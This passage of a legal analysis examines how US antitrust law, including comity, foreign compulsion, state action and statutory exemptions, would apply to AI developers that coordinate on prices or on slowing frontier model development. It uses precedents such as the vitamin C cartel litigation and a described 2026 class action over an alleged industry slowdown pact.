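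The political question doctrine does not depend on natural resources, so it may help licensees more than the OPEC cases on acts of state do. Frontier AI affects military power and relations with China, and governments are already negotiating about it. If a treaty limited training compute and an American customer sued developers for obeying the limit, the Justice Department could file a brief much like the one it filed in *Spectrum Stores*. A court would give the brief serious weight but would not have to follow it.

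A treaty could also help the claimant. Harlan wrote in *Sabbatino* that judges are better placed to decide a case when countries have agreed on the applicable law. Lower courts recognise an exception to the act of state doctrine where a treaty provides a clear rule, and the Supreme Court has said, in a case about whaling quotas, that interpreting international agreements is a normal task for judges. If the treaty set a cap but did not cover prices, a court could see from the text that the governments had never approved a price agreement.

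The retailers in *Spectrum Stores* failed partly because they could not describe any agreement separate from those the governments had made. A claimant suing licensees would need evidence that they had made an agreement among themselves, such as messages in which they settled on a price that no ministry had set or a training limit below the official cap.

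## When a foreign government ordered the conduct

A privately owned developer has no sovereign immunity, and after *Kirkpatrick* the act of state doctrine may not help it either. If a foreign government told it to join a cartel, it could plead foreign sovereign compulsion, but courts rarely accept that defence. Defendants have recently done better with comity, or respect for another country's laws and interests. Courts threw out a $147.8 million judgment against two Chinese vitamin C companies on comity grounds, even though a jury had found that the companies had not proved that their government compelled them to fix prices.

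### Orders and weaker forms of support

The Supreme Court set the main rule in *Continental Ore v. Union Carbide* (1962), which appears in the casebook chapter *The Role of Foreign Governments*. During the Second World War, Canada made a local subsidiary of Union Carbide the country's exclusive buyer of vanadium, a metal that hardens steel. Continental Ore, an American company, had shipped a vanadium product to a Canadian customer every month from March through December 1942, but lost the business in January 1943. Continental Ore alleged that the subsidiary had shut it out on Union Carbide's behalf, and that Union Carbide and another American producer had then divided the sales it lost.

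The lower courts rejected this claim because the subsidiary was acting as an arm of the Canadian government. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Canada had left the subsidiary free to choose its suppliers, and nothing suggested that any official had told it to drop Continental or would have approved of a monopoly. Canadian law permitted the subsidiary's conduct but did not compel it, so the defendants had no defence. If a ministry put a developer in charge of allocating a country's computing capacity, the developer would be in a similar position if it used that power against a rival.

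In *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), several oil companies had stopped supplying Venezuelan crude to an American refiner, and they said the Venezuelan government had told them to. Two of the refiner's leading shareholders were apparently out of favour with that government. A federal judge in Delaware accepted the defence and ruled for the companies, reasoning that a company has to obey the country it operates in, so its conduct becomes in effect the government's own. Without the defence, an American company that received such an order would have to give up its business in one of the two countries.

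The refiner argued that the order was invalid because the minister had no power to give it and had never published it in the official gazette. The judge refused to look into Venezuelan law, citing *Sabbatino*. But he noted that the oil companies had not procured the order and had not been exercising discretion delegated to them by the government.

According to the casebook chapter, this is the only litigated case in which a court accepted the defence. That may be slightly too strong, since in 1997 a New York judge also allowed defendants to invoke it in a suit against the New Zealand Dairy Board. The chapter also reports the criticism that the courts' approach suits the American habit of governing by statute but is unfair to companies from countries where officials get their way by persuasion.

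Between 1963 and 1973, Japanese television makers signed agreements on minimum prices for exports to the United States, and their exporters' association limited each of them to five American customers. American manufacturers sued, alleging a conspiracy to drive them out of business. Japan's trade ministry stated in writing that it had directed both measures to prevent complaints that Japanese companies were dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices). In 1983 the Third Circuit refused to end the case on that ground because it thought the ministry might have "merely provided an umbrella" under which the companies set their own prices. There was also evidence that many of the companies had sold below the minimums and hidden this from the ministry.

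The Justice Department told the Supreme Court in 1985 that the ministry's detailed statement should have settled the matter. The department pointed out that the United States sometimes asks other governments to restrict exports, and that they would be less willing to agree if their companies faced treble damages for complying. The same problem could arise if Washington asked a foreign government to make its developers hold back a dangerous model. The Supreme Court ruled for the Japanese companies on other grounds and did not discuss compulsion.

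### The American agencies' test

The Justice Department and the FTC explain when they will accept the defence in the Justice Department's *Antitrust Guidelines for International Enforcement and Cooperation* (2017). The guidelines were still on the department's website in August 2025, and the agencies do not appear to have revised them since. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the agencies will drop a case because of compulsion only if it meets three conditions:

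- the foreign government compelled the conduct, and a company that refused would have faced criminal or other severe penalties;
- the company could carry out the conduct entirely within that government's territory;
- the government gave the order as a government and not as a participant in the market.

As with the act of state doctrine, a decree capping training runs in data centres within the foreign country would easily meet the territorial condition, but one setting a minimum price for American customers might not. The defence would fail if the order told the developer's American sales subsidiary to join a cartel in the United States, or if a ministry gave the order only as a shareholder.

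The guidelines include an example that needs little change to fit AI. In it, a commodity is oversupplied on the world market, and three governments urge their producers to cut back together. One government then orders the cuts and threatens substantial penalties. Producers in the other two countries agree among themselves to make similar cuts, though their governments do not require them to. The agencies would accept the defence from the producers under orders and reject it from the rest. In a private suit, the producers without a defence could end up paying for the whole cartel's overcharge.

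### The vitamin C cartel

The longest case to test these arguments involved Chinese companies that sold vitamin C to American buyers. In 1997, after a price war, the Chinese government allowed only members of a subcommittee to export vitamin C. The subcommittee belonged to a trade chamber that the trade ministry supervised. Members had to follow an agreed export price, and a member that undercut it could lose part of its export quota or its right to export. If the lawsuit had been about those years, the companies would have had a strong case that the government had compelled their conduct.

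The rules had changed by 2002, the first year that mattered for the lawsuit. In November 2001 the subcommittee had agreed on a price of $3 a kilogram and on supply limits for the following year. The chamber announced on its website that the companies had done this "without any government intervention". China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) that December and later told the WTO that it "gave up export administration" of vitamin C from January 2002. The ministry repealed the 1997 rules, and the subcommittee adopted a new charter that made membership voluntary and let members resign freely.

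A new system of price checks began in May 2002. Exporters were to submit their contracts to the chamber, which would stamp them if the price was at or above a minimum that the industry had negotiated. Customs was to let through only shipments whose contracts had the stamp, known as a chop. The minimum was $3.35 a kilogram, but the companies often agreed on much higher prices. In June 2003, six manufacturers settled on a floor of $9.20, although within weeks they were all quoting lower prices.

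Two American buyers, one of them the Texas company Animal Science Products, sued in New York in January 2005. The four main manufacturers did not seriously dispute that they had fixed prices, but said Chinese law had required it. China's Ministry of Commerce supported them with a brief in 2006, the first time the Chinese government had officially appeared in an American court. The ministry said the chamber was carrying out "a regulatory pricing regime mandated by the government of China".

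The ministry's brief quoted the 1997 charter's duty to follow the agreed price as though it were still in force. According to the plaintiffs, the brief never mentioned the 2002 charter, which dropped that duty. Judge David Trager gave the ministry's view "substantial deference" in 2008 but let the case continue so the parties could gather evidence. Judge Brian Cogan, who took over the case, wrote in 2011 that the ministry's statements read like "a carefully crafted and phrased litigation position".

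Some evidence counted against the manufacturers. The plaintiffs found that nearly all the shipments to the United States had gone out without a stamp. Qiao Haili, who ran the subcommittee, admitted that no company had ever been penalized for charging less than $3.35. The subcommittee also stopped meeting once the lawsuit began, although Chinese law supposedly required the meetings.

Three manufacturers settled for a total of $33.5 million. The fourth, Hebei Welcome, and its parent company went to a three-week trial in 2013. The jury found that the two companies had not proved that the Chinese government "actually compelled" their conduct, and set the damages at $54.1 million. After the damages were trebled and adjusted for the settlements and legal fees, the judgment came to about $147.8 million.

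The Second Circuit reversed in 2016 on comity grounds. It held that an American court is "bound to defer" to a foreign government's reasonable account of its own law when that government takes part in the case. The judges conceded that Cogan's careful review of the evidence would have been entirely appropriate if the ministry had not appeared. Animal Science Products complained that this rule would give a "get out of jail free" card to any foreign cartel with its government's support.

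The dispute reached the justices in the Supreme Court's *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome* (2018), where the US government argued for the American buyers and the Chinese ministry for the manufacturers. Justice Ginsburg wrote for a unanimous court that judges owe a foreign government's statement about its own law "respectful consideration" but do not have to accept it. They can also consider other materials, as Howe (2018), in *Opinion analysis*, explained on the day of the ruling. The weight of the statement depends on:

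- how clear, thorough and well supported it is;
- its context and purpose;
- how transparent the foreign legal system is;
- the role and authority of the body that makes it;
- whether it is consistent with what the government has said before.

Guidance that a ministry published before a lawsuit should therefore count for more than a brief it writes during one. Under guidelines issued a year before this ruling, the agencies defer more to foreign governments. They generally accept a government's formal statement that refusing to comply would have brought severe penalties, as long as it explains in detail how refusal would have led to them.

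### True conflicts and the second reversal

The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether comity protected the manufacturers. The key precedent on that question was *Hartford Fire*, the 1993 case about London reinsurers. The British government argued for the reinsurers that Parliament had set up a complete system for regulating their market and that their conduct was lawful under it. The Court found no conflict between the two countries' laws, because the reinsurers could have obeyed both. A "true conflict" exists only if foreign law requires something that American law forbids. A foreign government's strong policy of permitting or encouraging the conduct is not enough.

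*Hartford Fire* did not settle what a court should do once it finds a true conflict. The Second Circuit weighs the conflict together with other factors drawn from two earlier cases. In *Timberlane v. Bank of America* (1976), the Ninth Circuit listed seven factors for deciding whether to apply American antitrust law abroad. The Third Circuit expanded the list to ten in *Mannington Mills v. Congoleum* (1979). The table shows how the Second Circuit applied that list in August 2021, when it dismissed the vitamin C case for the second time, by two votes to one.

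| *Mannington Mills* factor | The Second Circuit's view in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Degree of conflict with foreign law or policy | True conflict; strongly favours dismissal |
| Nationality of the parties | Chinese defendants; favours dismissal |
| Importance of the conduct in the US compared with abroad | The companies made their agreements in China; favours dismissal |
| Remedy abroad, or a case already pending there | No known foreign case, but the US could go to the WTO; neutral |
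| Intent to harm American commerce, and foreseeability of harm | Foreseeable harm; probably against dismissal |
| Effect on foreign relations | China objected and the State Department was silent; favours dismissal |
| Whether relief would put a party under conflicting legal duties | Not weighed separately from the true conflict |
| Whether the court can make its order effective | Uncertain in China; neutral |
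| Whether the US would accept a similar order from a foreign court | It would not; strongly favours dismissal |
| Whether a treaty covers the issue | Not relevant |

Judge Nardini, writing for the majority, focused on what Chinese law required on its face and gave little weight to how officials had enforced it. The 2002 rules required the chamber to report "industry-wide negotiated prices" to customs. Nardini read this, along with the chamber's records, to mean that the manufacturers had to negotiate actual market prices as well as the $3.35 minimum. He reasoned that resigning from the subcommittee would not have released them, because the duty applied to the whole industry.

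China's statement to the WTO did not change his mind. He thought China might have handed its controls to the chamber without abolishing them, or might have exaggerated to the WTO.

Nardini also explained why the manufacturers could win on comity after a jury had rejected their claim of compulsion. Compulsion depends on the pressure on the company, so a court asks whether refusing carried a real risk of severe penalties. It also excuses only the conduct that the government compelled. Comity rests on respect for the foreign state, so in his view the penalties do not matter, and a true conflict can exist even if the foreign law leaves companies some choice about how to comply. The majority did not decide whether the manufacturers also had a defence of compulsion.

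This makes comity easier to prove than compulsion and more useful to defendants, because it can defeat an entire lawsuit. A defendant sued in New York that can point to a foreign rule requiring coordination would have little reason to prove compulsion. The US government had told the Supreme Court that compulsion might have been the better way to analyse the case, and that seems right. A jury had heard three weeks of evidence on whether the foreign government forced the companies to act, and the comity ruling made the jury's answer irrelevant.

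Judge Wesley dissented because he thought Chinese law had not required the manufacturers to agree on prices. They could have resigned from the subcommittee and each set its own price at or above the minimum. In *Fisher v. Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court had held that landlords who all obeyed the same rent ordinance had not conspired. By the same reasoning, the manufacturers would not have conspired if each had only obeyed the minimum.

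Even if the law required the manufacturers to agree on a minimum price, Wesley continued, it did not require them to agree on anything higher. An executive of one manufacturer had testified that his company was free to set prices above $3.35. Wesley would have upheld the judgment or, at the very least, sent the case back to calculate damages on prices above the minimum. The plaintiffs said their expert had already done much of this calculation by assuming that the government would have strictly enforced the $3.35 floor.

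Wesley has the better argument. The majority is right that exporters cannot reach a negotiated price without negotiating, so there may have been a true conflict over the minimum. But a conflict over the minimum does not explain why the manufacturers tried to charge $9.20. The majority relied on general phrases such as "coordinate export price" to find a duty to fix market prices too, although the chamber had said it limited "the floor prices but not the ceiling prices".

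The appeals court majority had described its ruling as an interpretation of the Sherman Act rather than a refusal to hear the case, although the manufacturers had never made that argument. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical* calls the majority's approach "prescriptive comity abstention". The plaintiffs went back to the Supreme Court in 2022 and argued, again relying on *Empagran*, that it had already settled how far the Act reaches. The justices refused to hear the case on 3 October 2022, according to the docket of *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* (2022), so the plaintiffs got nothing from the two remaining defendants after more than 17 years.

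The refusal left the 2021 ruling binding on federal trial courts in New York, so that is where a foreign ministry's support for the defendants is most likely to end a case on grounds of comity. But New York is also the best place to defeat an act of state defence, because of *Celestin*. A claimant suing state-directed AI developers might do better in Chicago, where the law on the FTAIA and on acts of state is nearly as favourable.

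Two of the factors could favour an AI claimant more than they did the vitamin C buyers. The State Department never took a side in the vitamin C case. The Solicitor General had criticised the 2016 decision for giving China's objections too much weight, but the majority discounted this because he had not claimed to speak for the State Department. The US government would be much more likely to take a clear position on a cartel in frontier AI. A licensing treaty would also make the last factor relevant. If the treaty did not cover prices, or required developers to compete on them, a member state's order to fix prices would deserve less respect.

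Comity is less of an obstacle when the Justice Department itself brings the case. Its guidelines say that a decision to bring a case already takes foreign policy into account, and that courts should defer to that judgment.

### Can a government supply the defence afterwards?

Critics of these defences worry that a government can rescue a cartel by claiming, once somebody sues, that it had ordered the conduct. Abbott (2018), in *The Supreme Court and Animal Science Products*, called the 2016 decision "a travesty" because it put a single statement from a ministry above the rights of American buyers. He argued that judges should apply the laws Congress has passed and leave foreign policy to Congress and the President.

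The vitamin C record gives this criticism some support. In 2005 an employee of one manufacturer wrote in an email that there was no need to worry, because the ministry was helping with the lawsuit and would take most of the responsibility even if they lost. The employee added that in future the company would have to do many things in "a more hidden and smart way", which suggests that the employee did not believe the company was simply obeying the law.

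But the ministry did not invent the whole system for the lawsuit, since the 2002 rules and the minimum price were real. In December 2003, more than a year before anyone sued, the US Trade Representative told Congress that China still controlled the prices of several products. The manufacturers' expert also said that Chinese officials often apply general rules through spoken instructions and telephone calls. A company could therefore be under heavy pressure without having a document to prove it.

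The main reply to the critics is that companies should not owe damages for obeying the law. A developer cannot overrule a binding order from its government, and American treble damages would punish the developer for the government's choice. The majority in the vitamin C case added that the United States would expect a Chinese court to excuse an American exporter that had followed American law. This is a good argument for excusing conduct that the law actually required, but not for excusing anything more.

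A developer also has more influence over its government than this reply suggests. In a 1958 case about a Swiss company, the Supreme Court observed that a foreign company is well placed to plead with its own government for an exception. Some later courts have required defendants claiming compulsion to show that they made a real effort to comply with American law. The vitamin C manufacturers had not asked the Chinese authorities to bring their export rules into line with American law.

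The fairest rule would excuse a developer only for what an order in force at the time required. This would protect companies that only did what they were ordered to do, and a government could do little to excuse a cartel after the fact. But a government could still order a cartel in advance because its developers wanted one. Congress could bar the defence, as the NOPEC bill would for oil and gas. Abbott suggests that countries agree not to defend their exporters' cartels in one another's courts.

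### The evidence that would decide an AI case

In an American court, a judge or jury would need answers to five questions about the government's role. European competition law has its own version of the defence.

1. **Is there a written order?** The judge in *Interamerican* accepted an order that the government had never published, so a document may not be essential. Without one, though, the developer would depend on its government's word, and since 2018 American judges have been free to doubt it. The wording matters too: a general warning against low prices, like the Chinese market regulator's in September 2026, would not be enough.

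2. **When was it in force?** If developers began fixing prices in March and the decree took effect in June, it cannot excuse the first three months. The court should also check for later repeals or exceptions, since the vitamin C dispute turned largely on rules that had changed in 2002.

3. **What were the penalties?** Losing a licence to build frontier AI would surely be severe enough for compulsion. But the claimant could still win on this point by showing that other developers had ignored the order and kept their licences. Under the 2021 ruling, that evidence would do little to defeat a comity defence in New York.

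4. **Did the order fix the price or require the developers to agree on one?** If a ministry sets a minimum price itself and each developer separately obeys, there is probably no conspiracy and no need for a defence. If the ministry requires developers to negotiate a price with each other, they have a true conflict. If it merely allows them to negotiate, *Continental Ore* applies and they have no defence.

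The choice of approach also affects how much a customer can recover. Suppose model access would cost $4 per million tokens in a competitive market, a decree requires developers to agree on a minimum of $5, and they agree to charge $8. A customer that uses 100 billion tokens a month overpays by $400,000, of which $100,000 is due to the decree and $300,000 to the developers' own choice. For each month, the customer could recover $900,000 after trebling under Wesley's approach, but might recover nothing under the majority's.

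5. **Did the developers ask for the order?** US antitrust law generally does not punish companies for lobbying American governments, even for rules that restrict competition. The agencies apply the same principle to genuine lobbying of foreign governments, but not to a sham that is really meant to disrupt a competitor's business. Private plaintiffs do not have to follow the agencies' policy. They could cite *Sisal Sales*, in which companies were liable for a monopoly even though they had obtained favourable legislation in Mexico. The most damaging evidence would be messages in which the developers settled on a price and then sent the ministry a draft decree containing it.

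## When the US government directed or approved the conduct

A developer that restrained competition because the US government wanted it to cannot rely on sovereign immunity, the act of state doctrine or foreign compulsion. It needs authority from Congress, and an official's encouragement is almost never a substitute. Neither the President nor any agency has a general power to waive the Sherman Act. The Justice Department can decline to sue, but customers and state attorneys general can still sue on their own.

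### The state-action doctrine

In the state-action doctrine, "state" means a US state, such as California or Texas, rather than a national government. The doctrine is therefore a less obvious defence for a state-backed company than its name suggests. It comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), which concerned a California programme that kept much of the state's raisin crop off the market to raise the price. One part of California grew almost all the raisins that Americans ate, and growers there could freely sell only 30% of their standard raisins from the 1940 harvest. The Supreme Court assumed that the programme would have broken the Sherman Act if private growers had organised it themselves, but upheld it because it found no sign that Congress had meant to stop a state from carrying out its own legislature's policy.

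The Court added that a state cannot protect private companies simply by authorising them to break the Act. Under the two-part test set by *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), a private company has a defence only if the restraint is a clearly expressed state policy and the state actively supervises it. In that case, California required wine producers to file resale prices with the state, and wholesalers that charged less risked a fine or the loss of their licence. The scheme passed the first part of the test but failed the second, because no official set the prices or checked whether they were reasonable.

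In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Court applied the supervision requirement to a state agency. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. The board had sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists, who charged less than dentists, to stop whitening teeth. The Court held that a board controlled by active members of the trade it regulates needs supervision by someone outside that trade. The supervisor must review the substance of each decision and be able to veto or change it.

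A foreign state cannot use the state-action doctrine, because the doctrine rests on the place of the fifty states in the American constitutional system. A company that follows federal instructions cannot use it either. Congress wrote the Sherman Act and can amend it, so a court has no other legislature's policy to respect.

A US state could use the doctrine to protect AI developers by regulating them itself. If California set a minimum price for model access and its officials reviewed that price every quarter, developers that charged it would have a good defence under *Parker*, although applying the price to customers in other states would raise separate constitutional problems. If California instead let a board of licensees' employees choose the price, the developers would be in the same position as the dentists.

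### Federal ownership

The United States itself cannot be sued under antitrust law. In *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), a company that had made mail sacks accused the Postal Service of trying to create a monopoly in their production. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Congress had allowed people to sue the Postal Service, but the Sherman Act applies only to a "person", and the Court held that the Postal Service was part of the government, not a separate person. The Court noted that, unlike private companies, the Postal Service had public duties, did not seek profits and could not set its own prices.

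Two years later Congress made the Postal Service subject to antitrust law for products on which it competes with private companies. It has made no such rule for AI. A laboratory inside the Department of Energy could therefore sell model access without risk under the Sherman Act, but a private developer that agreed on prices with it would not have the same protection.

The 5% federal stake in OpenAI that the two sides reportedly discussed in 2026 would not make the company part of the government. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), the Supreme Court did treat Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government, because a special statute had created it to pursue public goals and the government kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. *Lebron* was a free speech case, and a court might require more in an antitrust case. In an 1824 case about a bank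 partly owned by Georgia, Chief Justice Marshall wrote that a government that becomes a partner in a trading company gives up its sovereign character in that company's dealings.

A federal stake might even increase the company's antitrust risk. If the government held 5% of several rival developers, they could coordinate through it, as DeepSeek and Zhipu could through the Chinese state. The government would also profit from any cartel it was supposed to prosecute. That might make prosecutors reluctant, but it would not affect a customer's right to treble damages.

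### Regulation that displaces antitrust law

Congress sometimes regulates an industry so closely that courts conclude it must have meant to set antitrust law aside, even though no statute says so. The leading case is *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007). Sixty investors accused ten investment banks of conspiring over the share offerings of several hundred technology companies. The banks had allegedly made buyers promise to purchase more shares later at rising prices, or to pay inflated commissions. The Supreme Court held that securities law ruled out the antitrust claims, after asking:

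1. Does a regulator have legal authority to supervise the conduct?
2. Does it use that authority?
3. Could the two bodies of law impose conflicting requirements?
4. Is the conduct central to what the regulatory law covers?

The result is surprising because the Securities and Exchange Commission also disapproved of the banks' alleged conduct. The Court worried that juries across the country would struggle to tell forbidden practices from very similar ones the commission allowed, and that banks would avoid both.

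In 2026, a court could hardly have inferred that Congress had displaced the Sherman Act for AI developers, because Congress had not legislated on the vetting of AI models. The White House had proposed a vetting system for new models, which left companies struggling to adapt, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the June executive order behind the system as calling for a voluntary framework. The government may see leading models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

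A future licensing statute could change this for some agreements. If the statute required a federal regulator to limit the size of training runs, and the regulator did so, a lawsuit over how licensees had carried out the limit might well fail under *Credit Suisse*. A suit over prices probably would not fail, unless the regulator also supervised prices. Congress could also prevent an implied immunity defense by adding a sentence providing that the statute does not modify or supersede the antitrust laws. It did this in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and the Supreme Court in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) read that provision to rule out implied immunity.

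Even a regulator's formal approval may not shield conduct from antitrust law. In 1955 the Federal Communications Commission approved the broadcaster NBC's swap of its television station in Cleveland for one in Philadelphia. The Justice Department then sued, alleging that NBC had forced the exchange by threatening to withhold its network programmes. In *United States v. Radio Corporation of America* (1959), the Supreme Court let the suit continue because Congress had not given the commission power to decide antitrust questions. A federal safety office that approved a joint release schedule for three AI models would be in much the same position as the commission.

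Under *Keogh v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1922), a customer cannot recover antitrust damages for paying a rate filed with and approved by a federal agency, even if the sellers conspired to set it. The government can still prosecute the sellers. AI developers do not file their prices with any agency for approval, so *Keogh* does not protect them. A licensing statute that required such filings could prevent customers from recovering treble damages without mentioning antitrust law, a result its drafters might not intend.

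### Statutes that authorise agreements

Several federal statutes do let competitors work together. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 would give AI developers the most protection, and most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, but section 708 does not. It works as follows:

1. The President, or an official acting for him, finds that conditions may threaten national defence, and invites companies to negotiate a voluntary agreement.
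2. A federal official sponsors the agreement and runs the meetings under rules on public notice and record-keeping.
3. The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the FTC, must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve its purpose.
4. The agreement takes effect for up to five years, and the government can renew it.

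A company sued or prosecuted for carrying out the agreement then has a defence if it proves that the agreement covered its conduct and that the government actively supervised that conduct. These requirements closely resemble the *Midcal* test. The defence fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws.

In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to get more supplies to hospitals, whereas a pact to hold back AI models would reduce supply. Opponents would point out that the section's title refers to expanding production, but its text also allows agreements that "help provide for the national defense". A well-documented agreement to delay models that could help people build weapons might survive a challenge, but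 a shared price list would not.

Three other statutes offer less:

| Statute | What it covers | Protection | Main obstacle for AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb-Pomerene Act (1918) | Associations that only export goods | Exempt from the Sherman Act if they do not harm American rivals or manipulate American prices | Model access is probably a service |
| Export Trading Company Act (1982) | Exports of goods or services under a certificate from the Commerce Department | No prosecution or treble damages; injured parties can still recover their actual loss | Covers exports only |
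| National Cooperative Research and Production Act (1984, extended 1993) | Joint research, testing or production | Rule of reason; if the partners notify the agencies, actual damages only | Excludes most limits on members' own separate research |

The export statutes would not allow American licensees to join a worldwide cartel. In 1949 a federal judge in New York held that American alkali producers could not use their Webb-Pomerene association to divide world markets with foreign competitors. The research statute suits a shared laboratory for testing dangerous capabilities, but it would not protect a promise by each member to slow its own work.

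The Defense Production Act treats binding orders differently from voluntary agreements. Under section 707, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for acts that result from complying with a binding order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If the government used the Act to make a developer reserve computing capacity for the military, other customers could not recover damages from the developer for the resulting shortage. But the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to suspend its models relied on export controls, so section 707 would not apply.

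### Comsat's two roles

The closest American precedent for a licensee in an international regime is Comsat. In 1962 Congress created this private company, which sold shares to the public, to represent the United States in a global satellite system. The system became Intelsat, a consortium set up by treaty, in which state telephone monopolies represented most other countries. Comsat therefore had a public role in Intelsat's decisions and a private business carrying calls and broadcasts for paying customers.

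PanAmSat, a new private satellite company, sued Comsat for allegedly conspiring with other Intelsat members to keep it out of the market. In *Alpha Lyracom v. Comsat* (1991), the Second Circuit held that Comsat was immune for what it did as the American representative in Intelsat, but not for what it did as an ordinary carrier. The 1962 statute said that Comsat's activities had to be consistent with antitrust law, but the court did not think Congress had meant to penalise the company for acting as the country's representative. PanAmSat was allowed to rewrite its complaint around Comsat's conduct as a carrier, but it lost in 1997.

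By the same reasoning, if a statute made a licensee the American delegate to an AI licensing body, the company could vote for a cap on training compute without fear of an antitrust suit. It would lose that protection if it then agreed with the other delegates on what to charge customers. The hard cases would be votes that helped the company's own business, such as a vote against licensing a new competitor. That vote is part of the public role, but a cartel member would also want to cast it.

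In 2000 Congress narrowed Comsat's immunity, removing any privilege that came from its position in Intelsat and protecting the company only when it carried out a "specific, written instruction" from the US government. This would be a much better rule for AI than the earlier immunity, because officials would have to take responsibility for each restraint and a court could compare the company's conduct with the written instruction.

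### Winks, requests and informal licence conditions

*Socony-Vacuum*, the 1940 decision on gasoline prices, also dealt with unofficial approval. The oil companies had begun their buying programme under the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal statute that let industries obtain antitrust immunity for agreements the President approved. The companies never got that approval, but said federal officials had known about the programme and encouraged it. The Supreme Court said that even if officials had "winked at" the programme, this would not have given the companies immunity, because Congress had specified the only way to get it. Besides, the companies had continued the programme after the Court struck down the main part of the statute in May 1935.

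The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, would be no better a defence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Neither promise restricts prices or output, so they should pose little antitrust risk. But the companies may have to discuss the minimum standards for internal controls, which are due by 31 January 2027. If they also agreed on release dates in those discussions, they could not cite the accord as federal authorisation.

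The same goes for informal licence conditions. Suppose an official tells three developers, in separate phone calls, that their next models will get through review more easily if nobody releases one before March. A developer that decides on its own to wait has not agreed with its rivals, so section 1 does not apply. Waiting becomes legally riskier if each developer does so because it knows the others have received the same call and expects them to go along.

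In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on cheaper cinemas. Each letter named all eight as recipients. The Supreme Court held that the distributors had conspired because each knew that the plan needed the others, even though there was no proof that they had spoken to one another. An official who passes the same request to rival AI developers could play the same role as that manager.

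A written condition under a licensing statute would be much safer. If a regulator forbade each licensee to release a model before March, the licensees would only be obeying the same rule, like the landlords in *Fisher v. Berkeley*. Even a mistaken official assurance can help a company defend itself against prosecution. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that a company could defend itself against a pollution charge by showing that an agency's regulations had misled it. This defense is harder to justify against customers seeking damages, because they did not mislead the company.

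### *Buist v. Anthropic*

A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 in federal court in northern California may soon test these rules. Four paying AI subscribers are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as users in Florida and California. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

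Most of the plaintiffs' evidence is public. On 12 September Amodei published an essay proposing that the industry slow down together, and the leaders of the three other companies voiced support that day. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to a July statement signed by senior employees of several leading developers.

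The complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs in *Twombly* had less, because they could show only parallel conduct. But a company can say that the industry should slow down without promising a competitor that it will do so. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows contact between the companies, although they could have spent those weeks discussing safety tests. The plaintiffs would have a far stronger case if they found a specific commitment, such as one to cancel a training run or delay a release.

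The complaint also tries to rule out any federal defence by stating that no waiver exists, Congress has enacted no exemption and no agency compelled the conduct. The first two points look correct. The third is correct for a joint slowdown, because the government's actions in June were an order to one company and a request to another, months before the alleged agreement. The administration was openly hostile to slowing down, so the companies could not even make the argument that failed in *Socony-Vacuum*.

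The plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk. Under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), asking the government for favourable treatment does not itself violate the Sherman Act, and the plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask for an exemption. A court can still admit such requests as evidence of the purpose of other conduct, as the Supreme Court noted in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). The evidence here is fairly weak, because a company that wants to cooperate only if it becomes legal would also ask for a waiver first. Altman's refusal to wait could simply mean that OpenAI thought its plans were already lawful.

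The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They also do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, which is sensible because good motives did not protect the engineers from liability in 1978. If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, they will probably argue that it is illegal per se because it limits output, while the companies will ask for the rule of reason. A judge might well agree with the companies, because courts have little experience with agreements about the pace of research.

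Damages could be large even if each subscriber lost little. Suppose a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less, and the class had 10 million members. The loss would be $20 million a month, or $60 million after trebling, and any one of the four companies could have to pay all of it. The $2 is only a guess, and the class would need an expert to defend its figure.

### An exemption, guidance or neither

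The companies have been inconsistent about how broad an exemption they want. In his September essay, Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away, so the administration was accusing the companies of using safety to protect their position. A narrow exemption had already made some progress in Congress earlier in 2026, when senators secured one in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

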